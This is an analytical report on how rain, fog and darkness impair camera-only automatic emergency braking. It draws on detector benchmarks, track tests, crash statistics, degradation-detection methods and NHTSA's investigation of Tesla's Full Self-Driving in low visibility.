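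*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) tested six detectors on KITTI images with rendered fog and rain. Accuracy fell steadily as the fog thickened but changed erratically as the rain grew heavier. None of Li and colleagues' edits put water on the windscreen. Drops on the glass probably reduce accuracy more than moderate rain in the air does, so tests that leave them out underestimate the loss.

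### Rain and fog chambers

For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues filmed a white Audi Q2 in an indoor weather chamber at the CARISSMA test centre in Germany. The car drove towards a stationary camera from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h. The chamber produced rain at 16 and 98 mm/h and fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. The researchers trained the YOLOv5 detector on real traffic images and recorded its confidence that the Audi was a vehicle.

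By day, fog reduced confidence far more than either rain condition did. In fog, confidence approached its dry and rainy levels only when the car was close. This is because, according to the fog formula, about 15 per cent of an object's contrast survives at 5 metres in 8-metre visibility, but less than 0.1 per cent survives at 20 metres. Few drivers will meet fog this thick, and a car at 50 km/h could not stop within the visible distance even on a dry road.

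In the dark, the detector often failed to find the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. Training on the right conditions does not help if too little light reaches the sensor. But the only light in the hall came from the Audi's own lamps. On the road, the headlamps of the car carrying the camera would have lit a target 20 metres ahead, so the detector would do better in ordinary night driving than it did in this test.

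The labels on artificial rain can also be misleading. Sezgin and colleagues call 16 mm/h light rain, though it is about twice the threshold for heavy natural rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN, a French chamber, a setting of 101 mm/h delivered about 83. Because the actual rain was lighter than the setting, results labelled with the setting overstate accuracy at that rate. The nozzles' small drops scatter more light, which has the opposite effect.

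Rain also varies within a single test area. Xia and colleagues measured 45 points in a field of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that two of the most realistic paths through it corresponded to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. The positions of the camera and target therefore matter, as well as the setting.

### Detectors on real roads

The clearest comparison of pedestrian and car detection in real bad weather comes from Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on more than 3,000 images from ACDC, a European dataset recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 50 per cent.

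| Condition | Cars, YOLO11m | Loss for cars, all five detectors | Pedestrians, YOLO11m | Loss for pedestrians, all five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.1% | – | 63.9% | – |
| Fog | 82.6% | 0–11% | 57.3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 83.5% | under 1% | 57.5% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 78.4% | 6–15% | 48.8% | 21–27% |
| Night | 65.2% | 22–34% | 41.8% | 35–49% |

*Average precision of YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, and the loss relative to each detector's own clear-weather score, from Mahin and colleagues.*

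Accuracy fell mainly because of missed detections. YOLO11m's recall for pedestrians fell from 55 per cent on clear days to 42 per cent in rain and 36 per cent at night, while its precision stayed between 72 and 75 per cent. A detector that fails in this way is more likely to leave a car without braking when it should brake than to make it brake unnecessarily.

Mahin and colleagues' headline figure is a fall in detection accuracy of up to 62.9 per cent at night, but this overstates the loss for the road users most relevant to AEB. The figure is an average that gives equal weight to cars, pedestrians, buses and trucks, although the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. It is also the result for the detector DETR, which scored just 19 per cent for pedestrians in clear weather.

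The clear and bad-weather images come from different cameras and places, which affects the comparison in ways that are hard to separate. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, whereas the ACDC images contain four or five. Crowded scenes tend to include more cars that are distant or partly hidden, so the clear-weather test was probably harder. A harder clear-weather test would make the measured losses too small, and may be why car detection seemed not to fall in snow. Testing on unfamiliar streets and training only on clear days make the losses too large. Brophy and colleagues found no consistent loss of detection in daytime rain, so some of the 21 to 27 per cent loss for pedestrians may not be caused by water.

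Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, avoid most of this problem by comparing day and night within BDD100K. They set the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x, a large general-purpose detector, so that it missed 20 per cent of objects on clear days. At the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night, depending on the weather. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back to 20 per cent, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At 25 frames a second, that is more than a thousand every second, far too many for a tracker to sort out.

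Taylor and colleagues reported much lower miss rates on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images. A single threshold for all conditions left 25 per cent of objects in fog undetected. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses below 20 per cent but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The lower miss rates suggest that darkness is harder to compensate for than fog.

Hu and colleagues also tested 3D detection on real images from nuScenes, another driving dataset. After training on daytime images, MonoGround scored 7.0 per cent at night, and 15.7 per cent with adaptation. After training on sunny scenes, it scored 8.0 per cent on rainy ones, and 12.9 per cent with adaptation. A version trained on night images scored only 1.1 per cent on daytime ones. Daylight is no harder for a camera than darkness, so a difference between training and test images can greatly reduce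 accuracy by itself, although the night version probably also had fewer training images.

### Why fog ranks last in one test and first in another

Fog was the worst daytime condition in the chamber but one of the mildest on real roads, mainly because its density differed. Sezgin and colleagues used fog with 8 metres' visibility, while ACDC's fog label covers a range of densities. Ranking rain, fog and snow therefore means little without specifying the amount of each. Night is a more consistent problem. It was the worst condition for all five of Mahin and colleagues' detectors and, of the robustness layers, affected the production-grade camera most.

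Labelling may also understate how much real fog reduces detection accuracy. People who draw boxes on a foggy image may leave out a pedestrian they cannot see, and a detector that misses the same pedestrian is then not penalised. Researchers who add fog to a clear image keep the original boxes, so every pedestrian hidden by the fog counts as a miss.

Few of these studies sort their results by distance, although distance is central to braking. The chamber tests support the prediction from physics that fog hides distant objects first. Pedestrians are at a similar disadvantage because they fill fewer pixels than cars. Mahin and colleagues found that accuracy fell proportionally more for pedestrians than for cars with every detector and in every condition they tested.

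### How well artificial weather predicts real weather

A carmaker could test software much more cheaply if results in artificial weather matched those on the road. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked whether they match for networks that label every pixel of a street scene instead of drawing boxes. They trained the networks on images of European cities in clear conditions, then compared the networks' scores on artificially disturbed images with those on the real images in ACDC.

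A network's average score over 15 artificial disturbances predicted its score in real bad conditions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for night. The standard artificial fog lays a cloudy pattern over the whole image regardless of distance, so it can obscure a nearby car as heavily as a distant one. The night comparison used a "brightness" disturbance that makes images brighter, so a weak correlation with performance in the dark is to be expected.

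KITTI-C uses the same family of disturbances, so Hu and colleagues' fog scores are a weak guide to accuracy in real fog. Even a high correlation would show only that the same networks do well in both tests, and the accuracy losses could still differ in size. Distance-based fog should be more realistic, but Panwar and colleagues, who produced one such dataset, still advise checking any result on real measurements. The current release of their dataset has no pedestrian labels, so it cannot yet be used to test pedestrian AEB.

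### From a detector's score to a braking outcome

Average precision can fall sharply without affecting braking. Suppose fog halves the range at which a detector finds pedestrians, from 80 to 40 metres. If the test images contain many distant people, average precision will drop sharply. But a car at 50 km/h needs less than 11 metres to stop on a dry road, so it still has about two seconds to confirm the pedestrian and decide to brake. At 110 km/h the same car needs 52 metres, so even if it braked as soon as it detected a stationary pedestrian, it would hit them at about 53 km/h.

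A dangerous failure can also have little effect on average accuracy. If a raindrop hides one pedestrian for half a second, the average over thousands of images barely changes. But if this makes last-moment braking from 50 km/h start half a second late, the car hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h.

A tracker can make up for some single-frame misses, but only if the detector finds the object most of the time. Suppose that misses are random and the tracker confirms an object once it appears in three of five successive frames. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90 per cent of frames, the tracker will confirm that pedestrian within the first five frames 99 per cent of the time. This falls to 84 per cent if the detection rate is 70 per cent, and to 32 per cent if it is 40 per cent. Single-frame scores therefore overstate the effect of mild weather, where the tracker fills the gaps, and understate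 the effect of severe weather, where the detector finds objects too rarely for the tracker to confirm many of them.

Tracking helps less than this when a drop on the glass or a dark coat against a dark verge makes the detector miss a pedestrian in many consecutive frames. But the car is getting closer, and a pedestrian the detector misses at 60 metres may be easy to find at 30. A benchmark records the miss at 60 metres and does not take the image at 30 metres into account.

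The confidence score offers limited protection. Mahin and colleagues found that the average gap between the score and the true share of correct boxes was no more than about 2 percentage points for their three YOLO detectors in every condition, but for DETR it grew from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night. Even when scores are accurate, a missed vehicle gets no score because it has no box, as Li and colleagues point out.

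### How far the results apply to production cars

Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on clear-day images. Carmakers can train on far more night and rain footage, so production systems should do better in bad weather than the research results suggest. But some research detectors are too slow for a production car. Taylor and colleagues' detector took 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per image on a laptop's graphics processor, or about six images a second, which would be slow for emergency braking.

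One detector's results do not reliably predict another's. When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict in which weather another would reach the required score, they were wrong 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when they used measurements of the detector itself. A study of YOLO or Faster R-CNN can therefore show which conditions are worth testing, but not how often the detection system in a Honda or a Kia will fail.

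## Braking tests in rain and crash records

When the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, tested production cars in simulated rain, a third of the runs at 35 mph (56 km/h) ended in a collision. But in American crash records, AEB seems to work about as well on wet roads as on dry ones. These results are compatible because the track test counts collisions, while the crash analysis compares cars with and without AEB. Neither shows how a camera-only car performs in rain.

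### The AAA rain test

AAA drove its test cars towards a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead and relied on AEB to brake. In moderate to heavy simulated rain, 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) ended in a collision, according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021). Good Morning America reports that one third of runs did at 35 mph.

AAA's engineers simulated rain with a water reservoir mounted above the test car's cargo area, so the rain travelled with the car. A rig like this wets the windscreen but puts little water on the road or in the air further ahead. It suits a test of cameras because drops on the glass probably impair detection more than moderate rain in the air does, and because poor grip is unlikely to explain the collisions. Spray and wet tyres would make the task harder on a real road, but much real rain is lighter than the rain AAA simulated.

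Raising the speed from 25 to 35 mph roughly doubled the share of collisions. It also doubles the distance a car needs to stop on a dry road, from about 7 to 14 metres. If water on the windscreen prevents the system from confirming a stopped vehicle until it is 12 metres away, a car at 25 mph can still stop in time, but a car at 35 mph hits the vehicle at about 12 mph.

The published percentages combine all the cars in the test, so they do not show whether those with radar did better. They also include any collisions that would have happened on a dry day, so the effect of rain may be smaller than 17 or 33 percentage points. The cars were from 2021 or earlier, and in some models the cameras and software are now several generations old.

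### Newer tests at night

AAA's later pedestrian tests show that newer cars have improved, though in darkness rather than rain. AAA (2025) tested cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph, by day and at night, with an adult dummy crossing their path at a right angle. The success rate at night was 60 per cent, up from zero in AAA's 2019 tests, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*.

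That is a large improvement at a modest speed, but the failure rate is still 40 per cent. AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. The clothing helped some systems, but others stopped detecting the dummy altogether. Those systems may have failed because reflective strips break up the outline of the body and the training data contains few images of people dressed this way.

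IIHS has a much larger collection of track results. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* starts from 6,919 of its tests and analyses 5,894, covering 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. It uses time to collision (TTC) to describe how early the systems responded in different lighting. The analysis excludes invalid trials, outliers and trials without AEB, so it can show whether a system reacts later in the dark but not how often it fails to react.

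The most recent results come from preliminary US government tests of model year 2025 vehicles. The vehicles had trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026). The agency used this finding to support its proposal to delay the federal AEB standard by two years. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

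The release gives no failure rates, and its finding is about whether cars avoided contact altogether, which is a demanding criterion. A car that brakes from 80 to 10 km/h before touching the target fails, even though it has removed more than 98 per cent of the impact energy. Failures at high speed also may not be caused by the camera, because the system must commit to braking while the driver could still steer round the target. Low light tests the camera more directly, and the low-light result agrees with the night-time losses that Perez and colleagues measured in a production-grade camera.

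### A camera-only car against twelve others

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, ran an eight-month test campaign in 2023 that included one camera-only car. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 production cars from model years 2022 and 2023 with a prototype that used only lidar. Eleven of the production cars had both a camera and radar. The tests took place by day and at night on a German proving ground, without rain.

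The researchers identify the cars only by number, and the camera-only car is number 9. The makes tested include Tesla and Honda, which both sold cars without radar by then. The sensor table does not list how many cameras car 9 had, so the result may not apply to a car with only one.

The tests were harder than Euro NCAP's in several ways. A car approached a stationary vehicle at 55 to 125 km/h, compared with 10 to 80 km/h under the Euro NCAP rules of the time. In tests with a pedestrian walking along the road, the car drove at 45 to 85 km/h. Other tests used a child stepping out from behind an obstruction, cyclists, and a pallet or a tyre lying in the road. The full programme had 224 possible combinations of scenario, speed, position and light.

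The testers started each car at the lowest speed in a scenario and raised it by 10 km/h whenever AEB responded. Once AEB failed to respond, they counted all higher speeds as failures without testing them. They also counted a night test as failed if the car had not responded in the same test by day. In about 43 per cent of the runs, a professional driver steered away from an imminent high-speed crash, and the researchers calculated what the impact speed would have been.

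They then estimated how many real collisions each car would prevent and how much impact power it would remove, giving more weight to scenarios that are common or severe in real crashes. They did this once with European crash statistics and once with American ones.

| Measure | European weighting | American weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles prevented | 4th | 4th |
| Impact power removed, vehicles | 4th | 4th |
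| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists prevented | 2nd | 8th |
| Impact power removed, pedestrians and cyclists | 4th | 11th |

*Rank of the camera-only car among the 13 vehicles, from the scores of Di Lillo and colleagues.*

In dry conditions, the camera-only car outperformed most of the cars with radar in tests with other vehicles. One car with both a camera and radar prevented no collisions with vehicles in these tests, and two others prevented none with pedestrians or cyclists.

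The fall from second to eighth place came entirely from how the scenarios were weighted, because both columns use the same track runs with the same European-specification cars. Car 7B, which has radar, fell from fifth to eleventh on the same measure, so the change does not point to a weakness specific to cameras. Swiss Re keeps its weights private, so it is hard to tell which scenarios were responsible.

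The relative scores are also easy to misread. With American weights, the camera-only car prevented 72 per cent fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists than the lidar prototype. Di Lillo and colleagues at one point describe this as 72 per cent more collisions, which would be correct only if the prototype prevented half of the collisions. If it prevented 80 per cent, the camera-only car would have almost four times as many collisions as the prototype.

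Luminar, a lidar maker, funded the study, and the lidar prototype came first in both groups of tests. The researchers state that Luminar had no part in the design, data collection, analysis or writing. A bigger concern is that the prototype may not have been tuned to avoid unwanted braking, as a car on sale must be. A system that brakes on weak evidence will do well on a track where nearly every run contains a real danger. The dry weather favoured lidar as well as cameras. Each setting had only one valid run, so small differences between cars may be due to chance.

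### Crash records on wet and icy roads

The largest body of evidence from real crashes comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) links equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between January 2016 and September 2023.

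An earlier PARTS study estimated that AEB prevents 49 per cent of the crashes in which a car runs into the back of another. Crash records do not show how far each car was driven, so the researchers used cars that were hit from behind as a stand-in. A car's own AEB has little influence on whether someone else runs into it, and cars that spend more time in traffic are hit more often. In its simplest form, the estimate is

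E = 1 − (S₁ / R₁) / (S₀ / R₀)

where S is the number of cars that struck the vehicle ahead and R the number that were hit from behind. The subscript 1 marks cars with AEB and 0 marks cars without it. If there are 510 striking cars for every 1,000 struck cars with AEB, and 1,000 for every 1,000 without it, the estimated effect is 49 per cent.

The 2026 study looked for conditions in which cars with AEB make up an unusually large share of the striking cars, and did not estimate effectiveness again. For example, if half of all cars had AEB, and it prevented 49 per cent of these crashes on dry roads but none on ice, equipped cars would make up 34 per cent of the striking cars on dry roads and 50 per cent on ice. The researchers also checked the share of equipped cars among those hit from behind, in case newer cars are more common in some conditions.

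About 98 per cent of the 495,253 crashes happened on dry or wet roads. The share of equipped cars was similar on both and closely matched the pattern among struck cars. It was higher than expected on ice and frost, snow and slush, and mud or gravel, where there were only 83 crashes.

PARTS suggests poor grip or sensor limitations as possible reasons for the result on ice and snow. Poor grip alone could explain much of it. A car at 50 km/h that brakes 10.7 metres from a stationary vehicle can just stop on a dry road. On ice that allows a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², it would still hit the vehicle at about 46 km/h, even if the camera worked perfectly. A cautious driver can allow for ice by slowing down much earlier, but AEB waits until a crash is close.

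The finding for wet roads is reassuring about AEB in general, but it does not contradict the collisions in AAA's tests. Human drivers also see less and stop later in the rain. If rain raised the number of crashes by half for cars with and without AEB, AEB would still appear to prevent 49 per cent of them, even though cars with AEB would crash more often than in dry weather. Drivers may also slow down and leave larger gaps in the rain, which gives a camera impaired by rain more time. A "wet" road may also be one where the rain stopped an hour ago, so heavy rain could greatly impair AEB without changing the average for wet roads much.

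AEB's apparent benefit also varies with the driver's age. In the earlier study, its estimated effect was 52.3 per cent for drivers under 25 and 35.3 per cent for those aged 75 or over. Cars with AEB were overrepresented in crashes on curves, where it is harder for the software to predict which vehicle is in the car's path.

Weather, lighting and every other factor the researchers tested were statistically significant for AEB in the 2026 analysis. With nearly half a million crashes, even very small differences can be statistically significant. PARTS calculated that about a tenth of the crashes would have been enough to detect most of these effects, and it discussed only road surface, curves and driver age more closely.

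### Pedestrian crashes after dark

For pedestrians, the clearest evidence concerns darkness. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) compares vehicles with and without pedestrian AEB. For all light conditions combined, vehicles with it had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes and a 30 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes with injuries. But at night on unlit roads, the two groups did not differ.

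The same study found that the odds of a pedestrian crash were 32 per cent lower on roads with speed limits of up to 25 mph and 34 per cent lower at 30 to 35 mph, but it found no benefit at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP). Many fast roads outside towns have no street lighting, so the lack of benefit at high speed limits may partly reflect the same crashes as the previous finding. A car on such a road needs to detect pedestrians from further away, where its headlamps provide the least light.

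A newer, larger study found a smaller overall effect. MITRE, which runs PARTS, announced in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9 per cent. This figure includes cyclists and people using scooters or wheelchairs, whom a system designed for pedestrians may detect less reliably. That could explain some of the gap between 9 and 27 per cent, although the two studies also used different vehicles and methods.

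The 2026 PARTS study's findings on darkness seem at first to conflict with those of IIHS. Among 7,447 crashes that injured or may have injured someone outside the vehicle, whether the car had pedestrian AEB was not significantly related to lighting, weather or road surface. It was significantly related only to the ages of the driver and the person hit.

But this sample is too small to rule out a serious loss of performance in rain. If half of all cars had pedestrian AEB, and it prevented 10 per cent of these crashes in dry weather and none in rain, equipped cars would be involved in about 47 per cent of the dry-weather crashes and 50 per cent of those in rain. If a tenth of the 7,447 crashes happened in rain, that difference would be statistically significant only about one time in four. More crashes happen in the dark than in rain, so an effect of lighting would be easier to detect, but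 the study could still miss it if the overall benefit is as small as 9 per cent. The IIHS result is therefore still the better guide to unlit roads, at least for the older systems it covers.

### How many pedestrian deaths happen in rain and in the dark

Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark (ConsumerAffairs), and a third happen on the kind of dark streets where IIHS found no benefit (Streetsblog USA, 2022). The share in rain is probably much smaller, since it rains only a small part of the year in most of the country and fewer people walk when it does. The two groups overlap, because some pedestrians die on rainy nights.

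If pedestrian AEB failed completely in rain, fixing it would prevent about three in every 100 pedestrian deaths, compared with about nine for a complete failure on unlit streets. These estimates assume that one death in ten happens in rain and that AEB prevents 27 per cent of deaths wherever it works, a figure IIHS reported for crashes. They are crude, because preventing a crash is different from preventing a death, but they suggest that carmakers would save more lives by improving detection in the dark than in daytime rain.

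Walking in the rain can carry a high risk per journey even when it accounts for a small share of pedestrian deaths, because people walk so little in wet weather. Rain would also account for a larger share of deaths in a wetter country.

### Why crash records cannot isolate camera-only cars in rain

To measure the effect of rain on camera-only AEB, researchers would need to know which cars have no radar. The equipment records in the 2026 PARTS study list each vehicle's assistance functions, when it was built and sold, and whether it went to a fleet, but they do not describe its sensors, so a radar-equipped Honda and a camera-only Honda both count as cars with AEB. PARTS also requires models from at least three makers in each vehicle class so that its results do not identify a manufacturer. Tesla, which has sold many cars without radar, is not among the nine makers that supplied data.

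Even if crash records listed each car's sensors, they would include few crashes in rain involving cars with camera-only pedestrian AEB. If one in ten of the 7,447 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others happened in rain, half the cars had pedestrian AEB, and a tenth of those relied on cameras alone, about 37 crashes would remain. Chance alone would typically change that count by about six in either direction, while an effect of 9 per cent would change it by only three or four.

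Police reports also give little detail about how hard it was raining. The PARTS data have one category for precipitation and another for frozen precipitation, so drizzle and a cloudburst count as the same. The reports also do not record whether drops covered the camera's part of the windscreen. PARTS could not tell whether AEB was switched on and working at the time of a crash. A car still counts as equipped if the driver had turned AEB off or the system had shut down because its camera could not get a clear image.

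Tesla's decision to drop radar in mid-2021 may offer a way around some of these problems. Researchers could compare cars built just before and just after the change, which were otherwise similar and probably had similar drivers, and check whether the two groups differed more in rain than in dry weather. This would still test cars with several cameras rather than one, and later software updates could change how both groups brake.

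Comparing cars with and without AEB will become harder. Nearly every new American car now has it, so the cars without it are increasingly old. They also have older tyres, brakes and headlamps, all of which matter more on a wet night. A study that did not adjust for these differences would overstate the benefit of AEB.

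## How a system detects that its camera is impaired

Software can usually detect mud or ice on a camera because the covered part of the image stops changing as the car moves. Haze is harder to detect. It shortens the distance at which the detector can find a pedestrian, and an empty road in haze looks much like a road with someone hidden in it. A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance function, describes crashes in glare, fog or dust in which the system warned the driver late or not at all.

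### Measuring the quality of the image

Degradation detection is the part of a system that checks whether its camera can still see well enough. One sign of impairment is blur, which software can measure by how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Water or dirt on the windscreen weakens those changes. An empty road under a grey sky also has few sharp edges, so a sudden drop in sharpness is better evidence of impairment than a low value.

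Contrast can reveal how thick fog is. Lane markings are brighter than the asphalt around them, and by Koschmieder's law fog shrinks that difference exponentially with distance. If the difference is D₁ at a distance d₁ and D₂ at a greater distance d₂, the density of the fog is

β = ln(D₁ / D₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the paint is 60 units brighter than the asphalt at 10 metres and 30 units brighter at 33 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, which means a meteorological visibility of about 100 metres. The method needs visible markings that are equally fresh at both distances, and it works poorly in thin haze. With a visibility of 1,000 metres, the difference in brightness would shrink by only 7 per cent between the two points, and slightly worn paint could have the same effect.

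Software can find a blocked region by looking for pixels that do not change as the car drives. The road, buildings and parked cars move through the image, while mud on the glass stays in the same place. The sky and the car's bonnet also change little, so the software has to exclude them. The test does not work on a stationary car, so if the windscreen iced over while the car was parked, the car may have to move before the software can find the blockage.

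Other signals in the car can also suggest that the camera is impaired. Wiper speed indicates how much water is reaching the windscreen, but not whether there is fog or glare. The camera may also be impaired if the tracker loses a vehicle that should still be in view, or picks up new vehicles at 40 metres when it normally finds them at 100. Many low-confidence boxes also suggest a poor image, but a pedestrian the detector misses gets no confidence score, so the scores are least useful for the most dangerous errors.

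### The threshold and the response

The software can combine these signs into one score and treat the camera as impaired when the score crosses a threshold. It may also wait until the score has stayed past the threshold for a set time, because spray from every passing lorry could otherwise switch functions off and on again. In the spray tests by Walz and colleagues, a car cutting in at higher speeds blocked the camera for about a second. A three-second wait would ignore such events, but a car at 110 km/h would travel 92 metres before the system treated the camera as impaired.

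A sensible threshold depends on speed. To stop for a stationary pedestrian, a system needs to detect them at a distance of at least

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the time the software takes to confirm the pedestrian, and a is the deceleration. With half a second for confirmation and 9 m/s² of braking, that is 18 metres at 50 km/h and 67 metres at 110 km/h. If haze limits the detector to 40 metres, the camera is still good enough for town driving but not for a motorway.

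The mildest response to an impaired camera is a message to the driver. The system can also switch itself off or reduce its functions, for instance by continuing to brake for vehicles but not for pedestrians.

A car that controls its own speed can also slow down to suit its detection range. With a range of 40 metres, the formula gives a highest safe speed of about 82 km/h on a dry road and 69 km/h on a wet road where the car can brake at 6 m/s². AEB cannot slow the car in advance, because the driver chooses the speed until an emergency begins.

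### Why haze is harder to detect than a blocked lens

A detector that finds no pedestrian produces the same output whether the road is empty or haze hides someone. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a pedestrian within 60 metres, and the detector finds 95 per cent of these pedestrians in clear air but only 30 per cent in haze. When it reports nobody, the chance that someone is there is about one in 20,000 in clear air and about one in 1,400 in haze, which is 14 times as high.

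The software therefore has to use other things in the scene, such as lane markings, buildings and parked cars, to judge how far the camera can see. An empty country road may have few of these. At night, distant lamps can cause the software to overestimate the range, because a camera may detect tail lamps at 150 metres but miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at 40 metres.

Haze tends to thicken gradually, so no single frame looks much worse than the one before. A system that compares each image with those of the last few seconds detects a splash of mud but may miss a slow loss of range. Comparing the image with a fixed standard avoids that problem but causes more false alarms on featureless roads.

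### Misses and false alarms in degradation detection

A degradation detector can miss an impaired camera or raise a false alarm about a good one. For example, if the camera is too impaired to rely on for 10 of 1,000 driving hours, a detector that flags 90 per cent of those hours and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will produce 9 hours of correct alarms and about 20 hours of false ones. The camera is therefore fine for more than two-thirds of the time the alarm is on. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 2 hours but miss 4 of the 10 impaired hours.

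False alarms do more harm when the system responds by switching AEB off. In the first example, drivers would lose AEB for 20 hours in which it would have worked normally.

Switching AEB off when the camera is impaired can remove useful protection in the weather when drivers most need it, even if the system has detected the impairment correctly. Suppose 100 drivers on a wet road are about to hit the vehicle ahead. AEB would usually prevent 49 of the collisions, and with an impaired camera it would still prevent 20. If the system switches AEB off, those 20 collisions happen too.

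Switching AEB off makes the most sense when a poor image could make the car brake for things that are not there. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, however, rain and darkness mainly caused missed detections. In that case, it makes more sense to warn the driver and keep AEB on for whatever the camera still finds. If ice covers the whole lens, the camera can't detect anything, so switching AEB off loses no protection.

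### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and in another an injury was reported.

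On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step, after which NHTSA can seek a recall or close the case. The estimated number of cars rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 as NHTSA added model years 2025 and 2026. Crashes had risen to nine, still with one death and one injury.

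In 2024 NHTSA was asking whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed its focus to an alleged defect in which FSD's degradation detection failed to recognise an impaired camera and warn the driver. Tesla developed that detection system in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars, and sent it to existing cars as a software update.

NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where FSD again did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

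Losing track of the lead vehicle is especially dangerous under continuous assistance. If the software registers a clear road, it will not brake for the vehicle ahead and may even speed up.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a failure rate, because many owners may rarely use FSD in fog or low sun. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drive each month in each mode. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

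NHTSA has since requested data on 22 more reported incidents in December 2025 and eight in March 2026, according to two Tesla letters, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The letters' subject lines don't show how many of these incidents involved poor visibility. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it listed six recent incidents as potentially related.

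### Tesla's update and the radar document

Tesla began work on an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. NHTSA has concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

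Tesla has said that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the method gives the neural network raw sensor readings, it could preserve small differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards. But it could not recover detail from pixels that the sun has overloaded. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that use the method.

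In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA asks Tesla to break the warning process into stages and give the time each one takes. The stages run from when an obscurity comes into view, through when the system recognizes it and alerts the driver, to when FSD disengages. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

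NHTSA also requests data on the detector's errors. For two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requests the threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. A manufacturer facing complaints about phantom braking could raise the threshold too far, but NHTSA has not found that Tesla did so.

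In its fourth request, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title alone does not show that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

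Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By 5 December 2026, NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

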